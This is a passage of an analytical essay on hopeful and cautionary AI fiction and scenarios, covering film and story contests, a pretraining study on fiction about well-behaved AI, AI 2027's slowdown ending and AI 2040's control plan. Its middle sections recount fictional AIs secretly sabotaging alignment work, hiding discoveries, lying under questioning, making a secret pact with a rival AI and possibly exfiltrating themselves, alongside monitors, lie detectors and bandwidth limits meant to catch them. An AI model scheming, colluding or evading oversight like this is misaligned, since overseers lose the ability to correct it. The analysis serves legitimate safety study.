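By far the richest of these contests was for film. XPRIZE, which had previously run contests for technologies such as private spacecraft, joined Google and the talent company Range Media Partners to offer $3.5 million for hopeful science fiction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, was tired of doomsday films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*.

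According to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, entrants made a three-minute film or trailer and wrote up to 12 pages about the story. This was many times the space the Future of Life Institute had allowed for its safety question, but XPRIZE asked for a compelling and hopeful vision and did not ask how people had made that future safe. XPRIZE later acknowledged complaints about the judging and some of the videos, removed videos from its YouTube playlist, and promised to take an active part in the final judging.

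The Future Vision XPRIZE received more than 2,500 entries. The winner was *The Gifted*, by a filmmaker who works under the name Jeff Synthesized. *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) describes it as the story of an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, voice and diary, and creates an AI that starts to affect the world in unexpected ways. The prize includes $2.5 million towards a feature film and $100,000 to develop the screenplay.

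In *The Gifted*, which won the Future Vision XPRIZE, an AI spreads through a town's networks and quietly looks after everyone who lives there (*Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'*, 2026). The story is hopeful only because the AI happens to have good goals. If it were hostile, this would be a standard story about losing control, since nobody in the town agreed to it and an 11-year-old is unlikely to have tested it properly.

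The AI is kind in the story because the boy built it from the records of a loving mother. But those records contain what she wrote and said, not whatever made her care about him, which leaves much the same gap as the nurseries in Digital Nations. Even a perfect copy might love one boy much more than his neighbours. The alignment label for *The Gifted* is "assumed". This doesn't make it a worse film, and a screenwriter with $100,000 could still add the missing step to the feature.

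### A contest about what could go wrong

Two years after its positive worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute asked for creative works explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. This contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, ran from May to August 2024. Its brief stated that if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, humanity "should expect to lose control by default".

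The institute received more than 180 entries and planned to give $10,000 to each of five winners. It liked one film so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000, which brought the total to $70,000. The film, Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, is about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out why and how such an AI would act against people.

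The characters are doing worldbuilding in reverse, since they know the story ends badly and have to find a believable cause. Another winner, Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, could almost be a sequel to Core Central. A president announces a plan to a delighted audience, but the people who have to carry it out may not ask what all the new data centres are for.

The 2022 entrants would probably have written better worlds if the institute had run the contests in the opposite order, so that they could see works like these first. A film about why a capable AI might turn against people is an enjoyable way to learn that alignment is a problem.

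It kept working on hopeful futures afterwards. It supported Foresight's course and, in August 2025, published *Tomorrow's AI*, a website with 13 scenarios, some good and some bad. Readers can compare what people did differently in the good and bad scenarios, which is hard to do with a collection of only good ones.

### Novels for machines

Some people use the word hyperstition for a fiction that helps make itself true. Chi Rainer Bornfree, of AI for the People, suggested that hopeful stories might work this way on language models.

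In his funding proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook guessed that a typical training dataset contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70 percent of it. That leaves 300 million words about well-behaved AI. A language model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so doubling that amount would take 3,000 novels and cost about $7,000.

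Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had once made the same suggestion as a joke, writing in a sceptical post that if hyperstition were real, people could solve alignment with a few thousand books about AI behaving well. According to *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), his grant programme then gave Silverbook $5,000 for about 5,000 such books. Silverbook was also sceptical, and wrote in the proposal that any alignment strategy that depended on the internet being nice was already doomed.

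He produced the 5,000 novels by giving language models existing plots, because the models were bad at ending stories at the right point. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, his first progress report, he gave the example of a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion that doesn't turn evil in the third act.

### What Alignment Pretraining tested

The best evidence on the idea comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, developers shape it into an assistant. Most alignment work happens in post-training, and Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether the pretraining text also matters.

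The study compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Other language models generated these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

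The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the current AI's goals. The researchers had written no matching documents for 1,503 of the situations, so the models could not have memorised the answers to those.

| What the model read | Bad choices, situations with matching documents | Bad choices, situations without them |
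|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on examples of well-behaved AI helped greatly, far more than removing discussion of AI did, and the benefit lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Developers could use the method without restarting training, because adding the documents in only the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well.

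The evidence that gloomy stories do harm is weaker. On average, the ordinary model did only slightly better than the 50 percent bad choices expected by chance, and the extra bad examples removed that slight preference for good choices. They made no difference in the situations without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour and so was easier to correct. The harm lasted only when the researchers added the bad examples late in training. Filtering helped, but the filter removed safety research and general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil robots, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the stories.

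### What the experiment leaves open

Choosing the better of two answers is much easier than behaving well, and Yass's worry that an AI could score well whatever its goals also applies here. Tice and colleagues acknowledged that their models were too weak for more realistic tests, such as long tasks with access to tools. They also did not try the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, and could not afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance.

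Models that had read about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing unsafe code, starts behaving badly in general. The researchers warned against taking their results as evidence that the method alone can make AI safe.

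People who write hopeful worlds can still learn from the documents that worked. In many of them, an AI has a reason to do something harmful, considers it, and decides not to. Most prize-winning worlds have few such scenes, because their AI became safe before the story began. An author who wanted to help would have to show the AI being tempted and explain its decision, which would probably improve the story for human readers too.

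The author would also need a great deal of help. The 144 entries to the 2022 contest totaled roughly a million words. Even the smaller amount of text that Tice and colleagues used, 500 million tokens, is nearly 400 times as long as all the entries combined.

Silverbook's company, Hyperstition, supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for some of the team's additional experiments. For a later, more unusual experiment with the same researchers, it generated 40,000 stories about an invented kind of angelic being that always helps humanity. The researchers trained a model on these stories and told it that it was one of the beings. They hoped that fiction about treacherous AI would then not influence the model, because it would no longer treat those stories as being about itself.

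*Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's second progress report, describes mildly positive results. But the stories seemed to work less well than blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He also saw a danger in misleading a working AI about what it is. He had become more pessimistic about using fiction to give AI a good character, and compared the models to babies, who seem to prefer simple, repetitive plots. For the next experiment, he suggested something closer to a television programme for toddlers.

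## Success stories written by AI safety researchers

Silverbook's novels are for language models, but researchers who worry about AI have also written success stories for people. These stories begin with the alignment problem, which many of the 2022 entrants apparently didn't know about. If the gaps in the contest entries came mainly from that lack of knowledge, these stories should have smaller gaps.

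On 28 June 2022, around the time the Future of Life Institute announced its contest winners, Hobbhahn, MaxRa and colleagues sketched several success stories in *What success looks like*. They grouped the stories by how hard alignment turns out to be. In some, alignment causes no trouble, because it is easy or because people get lucky with the first powerful AI. In others it is hard, and people solve it by combining technical work with good governance. Kokotajlo would have called the first group easy mode, but the grouping at least lets readers see which stories depend on luck.

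A commenter on *What success looks like* doubted that an AI accident would lead to useful regulation. The commenter thought governments might fix the particular weakness and restrict how companies use AI in the affected field, while companies kept building larger models. Another commenter could easily picture a stable failure, because death is permanent, but found it harder to say what a stable success would be.

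In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in "Success without dignity" that fairly modest safety measures and some luck might be enough to avoid an AI catastrophe.

The most detailed success story is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the other ending, in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. They then returned to the point where the company could have slowed down and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control.

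### A leaked memo and a close vote

By September 2027, OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the Spec, the company's document on how its AI should behave. Two odd results reveal this. Copies of Agent-4 do some alignment research better after someone adds random noise to them, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage it. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover far too often.

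The results could each have an innocent explanation, but a whistleblower leaks a memo about them to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and the company form an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain then cuts off the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker models read all the messages and look for lies, and researchers use the lies they find to train a lie detector. Dozens of outside experts join the company's alignment team. They isolate copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research.

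All the copies claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, which is an easy lie to agree on without talking. Agreeing on false answers to follow-up questions is harder. If each of ten copies has a 90 percent chance of choosing the most obvious false answer to any question, the chance that all ten choose it is about 35 percent for one question, but only 0.5 percent for five in a row.

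In To Light, Yass wanted to question an AI without it noticing. These researchers let the copies know they are being questioned, and rely on the copies being unable to agree on a story. The contradictions reveal that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret the internal workings of AI systems and has hidden its discoveries, so OpenBrain shuts it down.

### Reading the next AI's thoughts

Agent-4 reasoned partly in a form that people could not read. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. Its developers avoid rewarding it for thoughts that look good, since that could teach it to hide the bad ones. They also use other programs to reword its thoughts in case they contain a hidden code. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

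In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-1 is still misaligned because it was trained in much the same way as its predecessor. But researchers can read its thoughts, so it can't plot much without being noticed, and they can see how its goals are wrong. They train many versions by different methods and compare each one's thoughts with the Spec. By January 2028, this has produced Safer-2, which has the intended goals.

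Kokotajlo and colleagues listed some methods the researchers might use:

- They limit what a model knows about its own situation during parts of its training, so that it is less able to fake good behaviour.
- They have AI systems debate each other, to reward true answers more reliably.
- They attack the model to find its failures, and study other models that they have deliberately made misaligned.
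- They spend perhaps 40 percent of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1 percent.

An expert could argue with any of these. For example, researchers who discard every model with suspicious thoughts may keep one that conceals them. Suppose a training method has a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned model, and readers catch 95 percent of misaligned ones. A model that passes is then only about 69 percent likely to be aligned. If readers catch 99 percent, the figure rises to about 92 percent, so much depends on how completely the written thoughts match the real ones. Lindsey reported that leading AI companies have since found written reasoning harder to rely on.

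The team gets Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because research now moves too fast for people to keep up unaided. They think they can keep Agent-4 under control, but it has just been caught sabotaging this kind of work, and a reader might want to know who checked its contribution.

### From readable AI to superintelligence

Safer-3 returns to a more powerful design that people can't read, but Safer-2 can, and each later model is supposed to oversee the next. The idea is sensible, but mistakes can accumulate. If each handover has a 90 percent chance of preserving the right goals, the chance that all five handovers preserve them is only 59 percent.

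Safer-4, which arrives in April 2028, is superintelligent. It does well on its tests, but AI systems wrote most of them. Some of the human researchers beg for more time and don't get it, because the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is close behind. The people in the story never fully trust Safer-4, but they go ahead with it because they have some evidence in its favour and fear DeepCent more.

This step also worries Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

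The alignment label for Safer-1 and Safer-2 is "explained". From Safer-3 onwards it is closer to "delegated", but the researchers delegate to an AI whose thoughts they have read, which is better than just naming an agency.

### A committee with an army of superintelligences

To stay ahead of China, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the Spec, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI.

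These rules make it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but they do nothing to stop the whole committee from plotting against everyone else. In the 2028 election, the members give both parties equal access to AI, partly from idealism and partly because they fear whistleblowers.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the committee must eventually give up its power or use it to end democracy, and that both are plausible. For example, the committee might split, giving Congress a chance to take control. The happy version depends on what they called "virtuous people winning power struggles", so its label on power is "assumed".

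### A bargain with the Chinese AI

DeepCent suspects that its AI is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. It adopts a quick alignment method that everyone present finds convincing, but it fails. American diplomats later offer a set of tests. The Chinese run them on computers whose security the AI, DeepCent-2, may already control, and the results indicate that it is aligned.

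In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. DeepCent-2 cares about computing power and research, not China, and will accept a minority share of the resources in space. Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 shows its government a decoy peace treaty. Around 2030, the two AIs help overthrow the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless coup, and most countries join a world government that the United States controls.

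Nobody aligns the Chinese AI. The American AI, Safer-4, makes concessions to win its cooperation, which works only if Safer-4 is as loyal as it seems. In the race ending, two misaligned AIs make a similar treaty and also build a Consensus-1. People there enjoy cures, wealth and peace and conclude that somebody solved alignment, so until the killing starts, they could easily believe they were in the good ending.

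### Kokotajlo's own test

In 2022 Kokotajlo warned that writers who needed a happy ending would be too optimistic about takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment and warning shots. The table shows how his own happy ending handles these three conditions and two others that matter in this story.

| Background condition | What happens in the slowdown ending | Favourable? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeoff | Superintelligence arrives about five months after Safer-1 | No |
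| Difficulty of alignment | Researchers find a training method that works within about two months | Yes, very |
| Warning shots | Agent-4 gives itself away before it harms anyone | Yes |
| Cost of readable reasoning | OpenBrain loses its lead but regains it within months | Fairly |
| What the rival AI wants | DeepCent-2 would rather bargain than fight | Yes |

The two months are more plausible than they sound. If Safer-1 speeds up alignment research 20 times, as it does AI research in general, they equal more than three years of ordinary progress. But Kokotajlo now thinks alignment needs longer. In the July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that a few months would probably not be enough even with expert AI help, and that people working without it might not manage in a decade. One of his reasons was that a clever AI can hide its misalignment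 until it is too late to fix, and Safer-2 could do this.

By Kokotajlo's own test, the ending is on easy mode for alignment. He and his co-authors more or less said so when they wrote that it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", that luck plays a part, and that they did not recommend it as a plan. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called it a "terrifying path". In 2022 he had wanted the Future of Life Institute to give readers this kind of warning. He and his colleagues also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something similar, and invited both companies to write ten pages about what success would look like.

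### AI 2040 and a longer slowdown

In July 2026, the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the version they do recommend. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as a co-author, explained the rules of the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. Kokotajlo's test allows this, since he had said that writers could propose very difficult actions, but it is still a lot to ask of a government. The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo gave about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. On those figures, the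 chance of both adopting the plan and avoiding catastrophe is about 4 to 17 percent.

The United States and China first find nearly all existing AI chips, an estimated 98.5 percent, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then jointly raise the limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep this AI safe mainly through control, which means making sure it can't do much damage even if it tries.

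One measure is a connection so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out of the building. At about 16 kilobytes a second, a hypothetical 10-terabyte model would take 20 years to send. That speed still allows more than 2,000 words of text a second, so an AI could send out misleading research much more easily than it could escape. AI systems from other companies and countries therefore monitor everything it does and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams constantly try to break the security.

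The researchers use these controlled systems to find out how to make AI honest enough for serious alignment work. Once they can trust the systems to try to solve alignment, they run billions of copies to work on it. Ideally, the copies invent a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove is aligned.

Plan A explains control well, but it leaves the solution for superintelligence to AIs doing research, much as the Alignment Project in Peace Through Prophecy leaves it to human researchers. Plan A's main improvement is that it describes how people would supervise those AIs while they work.

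### How long the pause can last

If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Alexander's post gives several reasons the pause might not last. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, a country could be training a dangerous AI on hidden chips, and better technology will eventually let people build one on much smaller computers. He wanted the work finished within a decade or two. If the agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and 36 percent of lasting twenty.

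Plan A is therefore in easy mode if alignment takes less time than the agreement lasts, and nobody knows whether it will. Plan A still allows much more time than the few months in *AI 2027*, and the extra time comes from an action people take, which is making the agreement.

Some critics prefer Plan S, which halts work on more capable AI before it reaches expert level. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' reply. They accept that Plan S is better if the agreement is stable and if more capable AI would be dangerous or of little help with safety. But they expect that even a well-run Plan S could collapse into another race within about a decade, and that a well-run Plan A would probably work. The disagreement is partly about whether expert-level AI can do the hardest parts of alignment research, which nobody can test until such AI exists.

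Most of the complaints near the top of Zvi Mowshowitz's list in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* were about politics or speed: America would never do it, China would never do it, and the plan is too fast or far too slow. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement asked why a frightened American government would leave superintelligence to private companies instead of taking them over. This is a good question, particularly because the President in the slowdown ending does something close to that.

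In Plan A, several companies in several countries reach the same level, and they have to publish how they train their models. This spreads power much more widely than OpenBrain's committee does. Around 2040, governments give aligned AI the final say over matters like nuclear weapons, while people keep running ordinary policy. An AI that refuses a madman's order to launch missiles would be very welcome, but the arrangement is safe only if the alignment work has succeeded, since by then no president can overrule the AI.

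### Ninety pages and 250 words

*AI 2040: Plan A* is 90 pages long, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, and has more than a dozen supplements. *AI 2027* drew on feedback from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. Teams in the 2022 contest averaged between two and three members, and the 20 finalists got a month of public comments.

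These researchers added the slowdown ending to *AI 2027* because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, not because anyone required them to answer a safety question. That ending starts with an AI that is already misaligned, so it had to explain how people dealt with the problem. According to Lawfare, they use the term "scenario scrutiny" for the way *AI 2040* works out a policy in detail.

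They also reached far more people. About a million visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and Vice President JD Vance later read it. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum still doubted that anything so strange would persuade politicians.

Length explains less of the difference than it seems to. The five steps of OpenBrain's alignment strategy take about 190 words, excluding the list of training methods, so they would have fit in the contest's safety answer. Few entrants could have written those steps in early 2022, before AI systems that reason at length in English were common, but a team could have written five steps of some kind, as Yass more or less did.

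AI safety researchers don't always explain how their good futures come about either. In *What Success Might Look Like*, a woman called Alice runs a company and stays in control of it in an economy full of superintelligences. The author describes the society around her in some detail but says at the outset that the aim is not to explain how it came about or to solve alignment. The story is labelled "assumed", like AI for the People.

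*What does success look like*, another post from the same community, argues that asking this question helps people notice what current approaches are missing. One example is what people should align an AI to if they could align it to anything. OpenBrain's committee discusses this with Safer-3 in the spring of 2028, but mostly tries to avoid answering.

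## How much a success story can show

Wagner told readers not to treat his story as a reason to think alignment would work itself out, and Kokotajlo and colleagues told them not to treat their happy ending as a plan. That leaves the question of what readers can reasonably conclude from a success story. It might support any of three claims:

- A good outcome is **conceivable**, meaning that someone can describe it without contradiction.
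- A particular route is **workable**, meaning that people who took the steps in the story could get there.
- A good outcome is **likely**.

Almost any story about a girl from a poor family who becomes a surgeon supports the claim that this is conceivable. If the author describes the scholarship, the exams and the night job that paid her rent, a reader can judge whether the route is workable and perhaps follow it. But to know whether a girl like her is likely to become a surgeon, the reader would need to know how many others tried and failed.

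Hopeful stories about AI are weaker evidence than they seem, even for the claim that a good outcome is conceivable. An author who writes only that an agency solved alignment skips the part of the story most likely to contain a contradiction. Readers can judge whether a route is workable only if the author explains it, and even then the route may depend on alignment being easy. To judge whether a good outcome is likely, readers need evidence from outside the story.

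### Why detail lowers probability

The probabilities in this part and the next two are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a story's good ending depends on six conditions:

1. The leading companies agree to slow down.
2. Governments find any hidden chips.
3. Researchers invent an alignment method.
4. The method still works on much more capable systems.
5. Nobody steals the AI.
6. The people who control it agree to share power.

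If the six conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of being met, the chance that all six are met is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, the figure is 0.6^6, or about 5 percent. Adding a seventh condition cannot raise the probability. A scene about how inspectors catch chip smugglers may make the story more convincing and more useful, but it makes the story as a whole less probable.

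The conditions in a real story are rarely independent. A government that is good at finding hidden chips is probably also good at protecting AI from thieves. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each condition has a 90 percent chance of being met in a competent world and a 30 percent chance in an incompetent one. Each condition still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all six is about 27 percent, compared with 5 percent if the conditions were independent. This is an argument for Wagner's approach of improving government first, since one improvement can make many later steps easier.

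A low probability for one story also doesn't mean that a good future is improbable. If ten mutually exclusive stories of good futures each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that one of them comes true is 50 percent. So a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a prize-winning world and gets a tiny number has learned little about the chance of reaching a good outcome by another route.

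### Stories that had to end well

All 144 entries to the 2022 contest were supposed to describe a good future, and they would have done so whether the real chance of one was 1 percent or 99 percent. Their happy endings therefore give readers no reason to change their estimate of that chance.

In the discussion under the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Czynski made a related complaint that anyone who tried to meet the ground rules "has written the bottom line first" and would have to torture the logic to reach it. This is a fair warning about how people reason, but it doesn't make every argument in an entry bad. Readers can still check those arguments, just as a jury can check a lawyer's evidence even though she knew what she had to argue before she began.

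The same applies to gloomy stories. Every entrant to the institute's later contest about the dangers of superintelligence had to write about those dangers, so the entries aren't evidence that disaster is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the ending of the slowdown version of *AI 2027* before they worked out how to reach it, so the ending isn't evidence that humans will stay in control. They gave their view of the odds outside the story, where they called its technical assumptions optimistic.

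### When a missing explanation is informative

Authors can write a happy ending without having a good explanation for it. If capable people try hard to explain how alignment was solved and can't, that is some evidence that the problem is hard.

A reader might, for example, start with even odds that alignment is tractable, meaning that people can solve it before they build an AI dangerous enough to need the solution. The reader might also expect capable writers with plenty of space to fail to give a convincing explanation 40 percent of the time if alignment is tractable and 80 percent of the time if it is not. A failure would then be twice as likely if alignment is not tractable, so seeing one would move the odds of tractability from 1:1 to 1:2, lowering the chance from 50 percent to about 33 percent.

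If the writers have only the contest's limit of 250 words, perhaps 90 percent of them will fail if alignment is tractable and 95 percent if it is not. If the odds were even before, a failure changes them to 90 to 95, and the chance that alignment is tractable falls only from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

| Writers' situation | Failure rate if tractable | Failure rate if not | Chance it is tractable after a failure | Chance it is tractable after a success |
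|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of space | 40% | 80% | 33% | 75% |
| 250 words | 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |

Because of the word limit, failures are almost worthless as evidence, but a success is still fairly strong evidence. It would still be easy to overrate a success, because these figures include a chance that writers convince readers with a wrong explanation when alignment is not tractable. If the readers were easier to impress, a success would be weaker evidence.

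How much weight several failures carry depends on whether they were independent. If eight teams with 250 words each failed independently, the chance that alignment is tractable would fall to about 39 percent. If those teams had plenty of space, it would fall below half a percent. But teams writing in the same few months of 2022 had mostly read the same research, or none, and could all have failed for the same reason. In that case, the eighth failure would add hardly any evidence to the first.

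How much is known about a problem matters as much as how much space writers have to explain a solution. Most writers in 1893 could not have explained, at any length, how a powered aeroplane would stay in the air and under control, yet the Wright brothers flew one ten years later. People who can't explain how to do something today may only be writing before it has been worked out. Their failure is more informative if they know the research well and are describing the next few years, when a solution would have to rely on existing ideas.

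A contest could produce better evidence if the organisers let experts write at any length, let them say they had found no solution, and paid other experts to look for mistakes. Even then, the result would mostly show how much people knew at the time.

### The argument against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky objected to using stories as evidence long before the contest. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461), he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that when he tried to introduce people to the topic of advanced AI, more than half the time they began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

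Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that storytellers and forecasters want different things. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, although this may be much more probable than a war that heroes win against robots. Yudkowsky thought a deeper problem would remain even if readers corrected for this preference for exciting plots, because a novelist has to pick one possibility, whereas a forecaster can spread her belief over many. He illustrated this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

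Readers give all of a story's details one short name, such as "the Matrix scenario", and discuss whether that scenario will happen. Yudkowsky put the information in such a scenario at 100 bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so this is one scenario among 2^100, or about 10^30. Someone who starts by asking whether it will come true has skipped nearly all the work, which is finding a reason to pick it over the others.

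He also noticed that people treat fiction as history. They don't believe that *The Terminator* is a prophecy, but they cite its nuclear war as if it were a real example of what happens when someone builds a clever AI. Yudkowsky caught himself doing it too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants would not make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

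Readers can make the same mistake with hopeful worlds. If an adviser recommends prediction markets because they alerted governments to the danger of AI in Peace Through Prophecy, the adviser is citing an event that Wagner's team made up. Czynski made this argument about the contest itself, writing that it was harmful for the Future of Life Institute to use fictional evidence as inspiration for which projects to pursue.

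But Czynski's version doesn't distinguish between using a story as a source of ideas and using it as evidence. Somebody can get the idea of an AI inspection agency from a novel, and the idea is no worse for that as long as they then look for real evidence that such an agency would work.

### What readers can still get from fiction

In reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai argued roughly, in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. A perfect reasoner would have no use for insight, because it would already have worked out everything that follows from what it knew, but people often give a possibility no weight because it has never occurred to them. A story can make them aware of it, and they then have to decide by other means how probable it is.

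One commenter thought that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, not from settings chosen to entertain. Another had found an amazingly useful new perspective in *1984*, but later decided that the book had made them too paranoid. Wei Dai accepted that readers need some skill to separate insights from distractions, and asked whether anyone could learn it.

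*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) describes another way to learn from imagined catastrophes, by remembering how it felt to react to them. A commenter on that post saw no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as people are clear about what it is evidence of. A prize-winning world is good evidence of what its authors knew and could think of in 2022, but poor evidence about 2045. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that Vinge's decision to write the character that way deserved some weight, though perhaps not much.

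Stories can also set goals, as Wagner argued with his comparison to a rocket company. A goal can be useful even if it is unlikely to be reached, but anyone choosing between goals still needs some idea of how likely each one is.

Writing a story can also expose missing steps. Digital Nations makes its digital persons anxious about thinking too fast because the plot needed something to stop them from rapidly improving themselves. This is a weak forecast, but it shows anyone who proposes to raise AI like children that they have to explain what would prevent rapid self-improvement. But good prose can hide a missing step, so it helps to have someone else read the story for gaps.

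### Scenarios that seem likelier than their parts

Adding details to a story can't make it more likely to come true, but experiments suggest that readers often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, which holds that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone.

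In their best-known problem, they described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose the second option. When the researchers asked another group which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56 percent made the same mistake. So did 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement on a scale.

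Two of their experiments are closer to worldbuilding because they were about the future. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about disasters in the following year. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 2.2 percent for any such flood and 3.1 percent for one caused by an earthquake.

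The other experiment involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though the combination had to be less likely. *Conjunction Fallacy*, another essay by Yudkowsky, advises readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

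The experiment does not show which of the two estimates was wrong. Forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break may have guessed too low because they did not think of an invasion, in which case the longer description corrected an oversight. Wei Dai hoped fiction could correct oversights like this. A reader of To Light who had never thought of questioning an AI about its expectations might have good reason to become slightly more hopeful. But she should then raise her estimate for good futures in general by at least as much as her estimate for the future in the story.

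Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios could help stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading. One reason is that people tend to overestimate the chance that a plan made up of likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the many unlikely ways it could fail. In the example with six conditions at 90 percent each, the plan fails 47 percent of the time even though every step looks safe. A writer can describe the success in one story but would need at least six to describe the failures.

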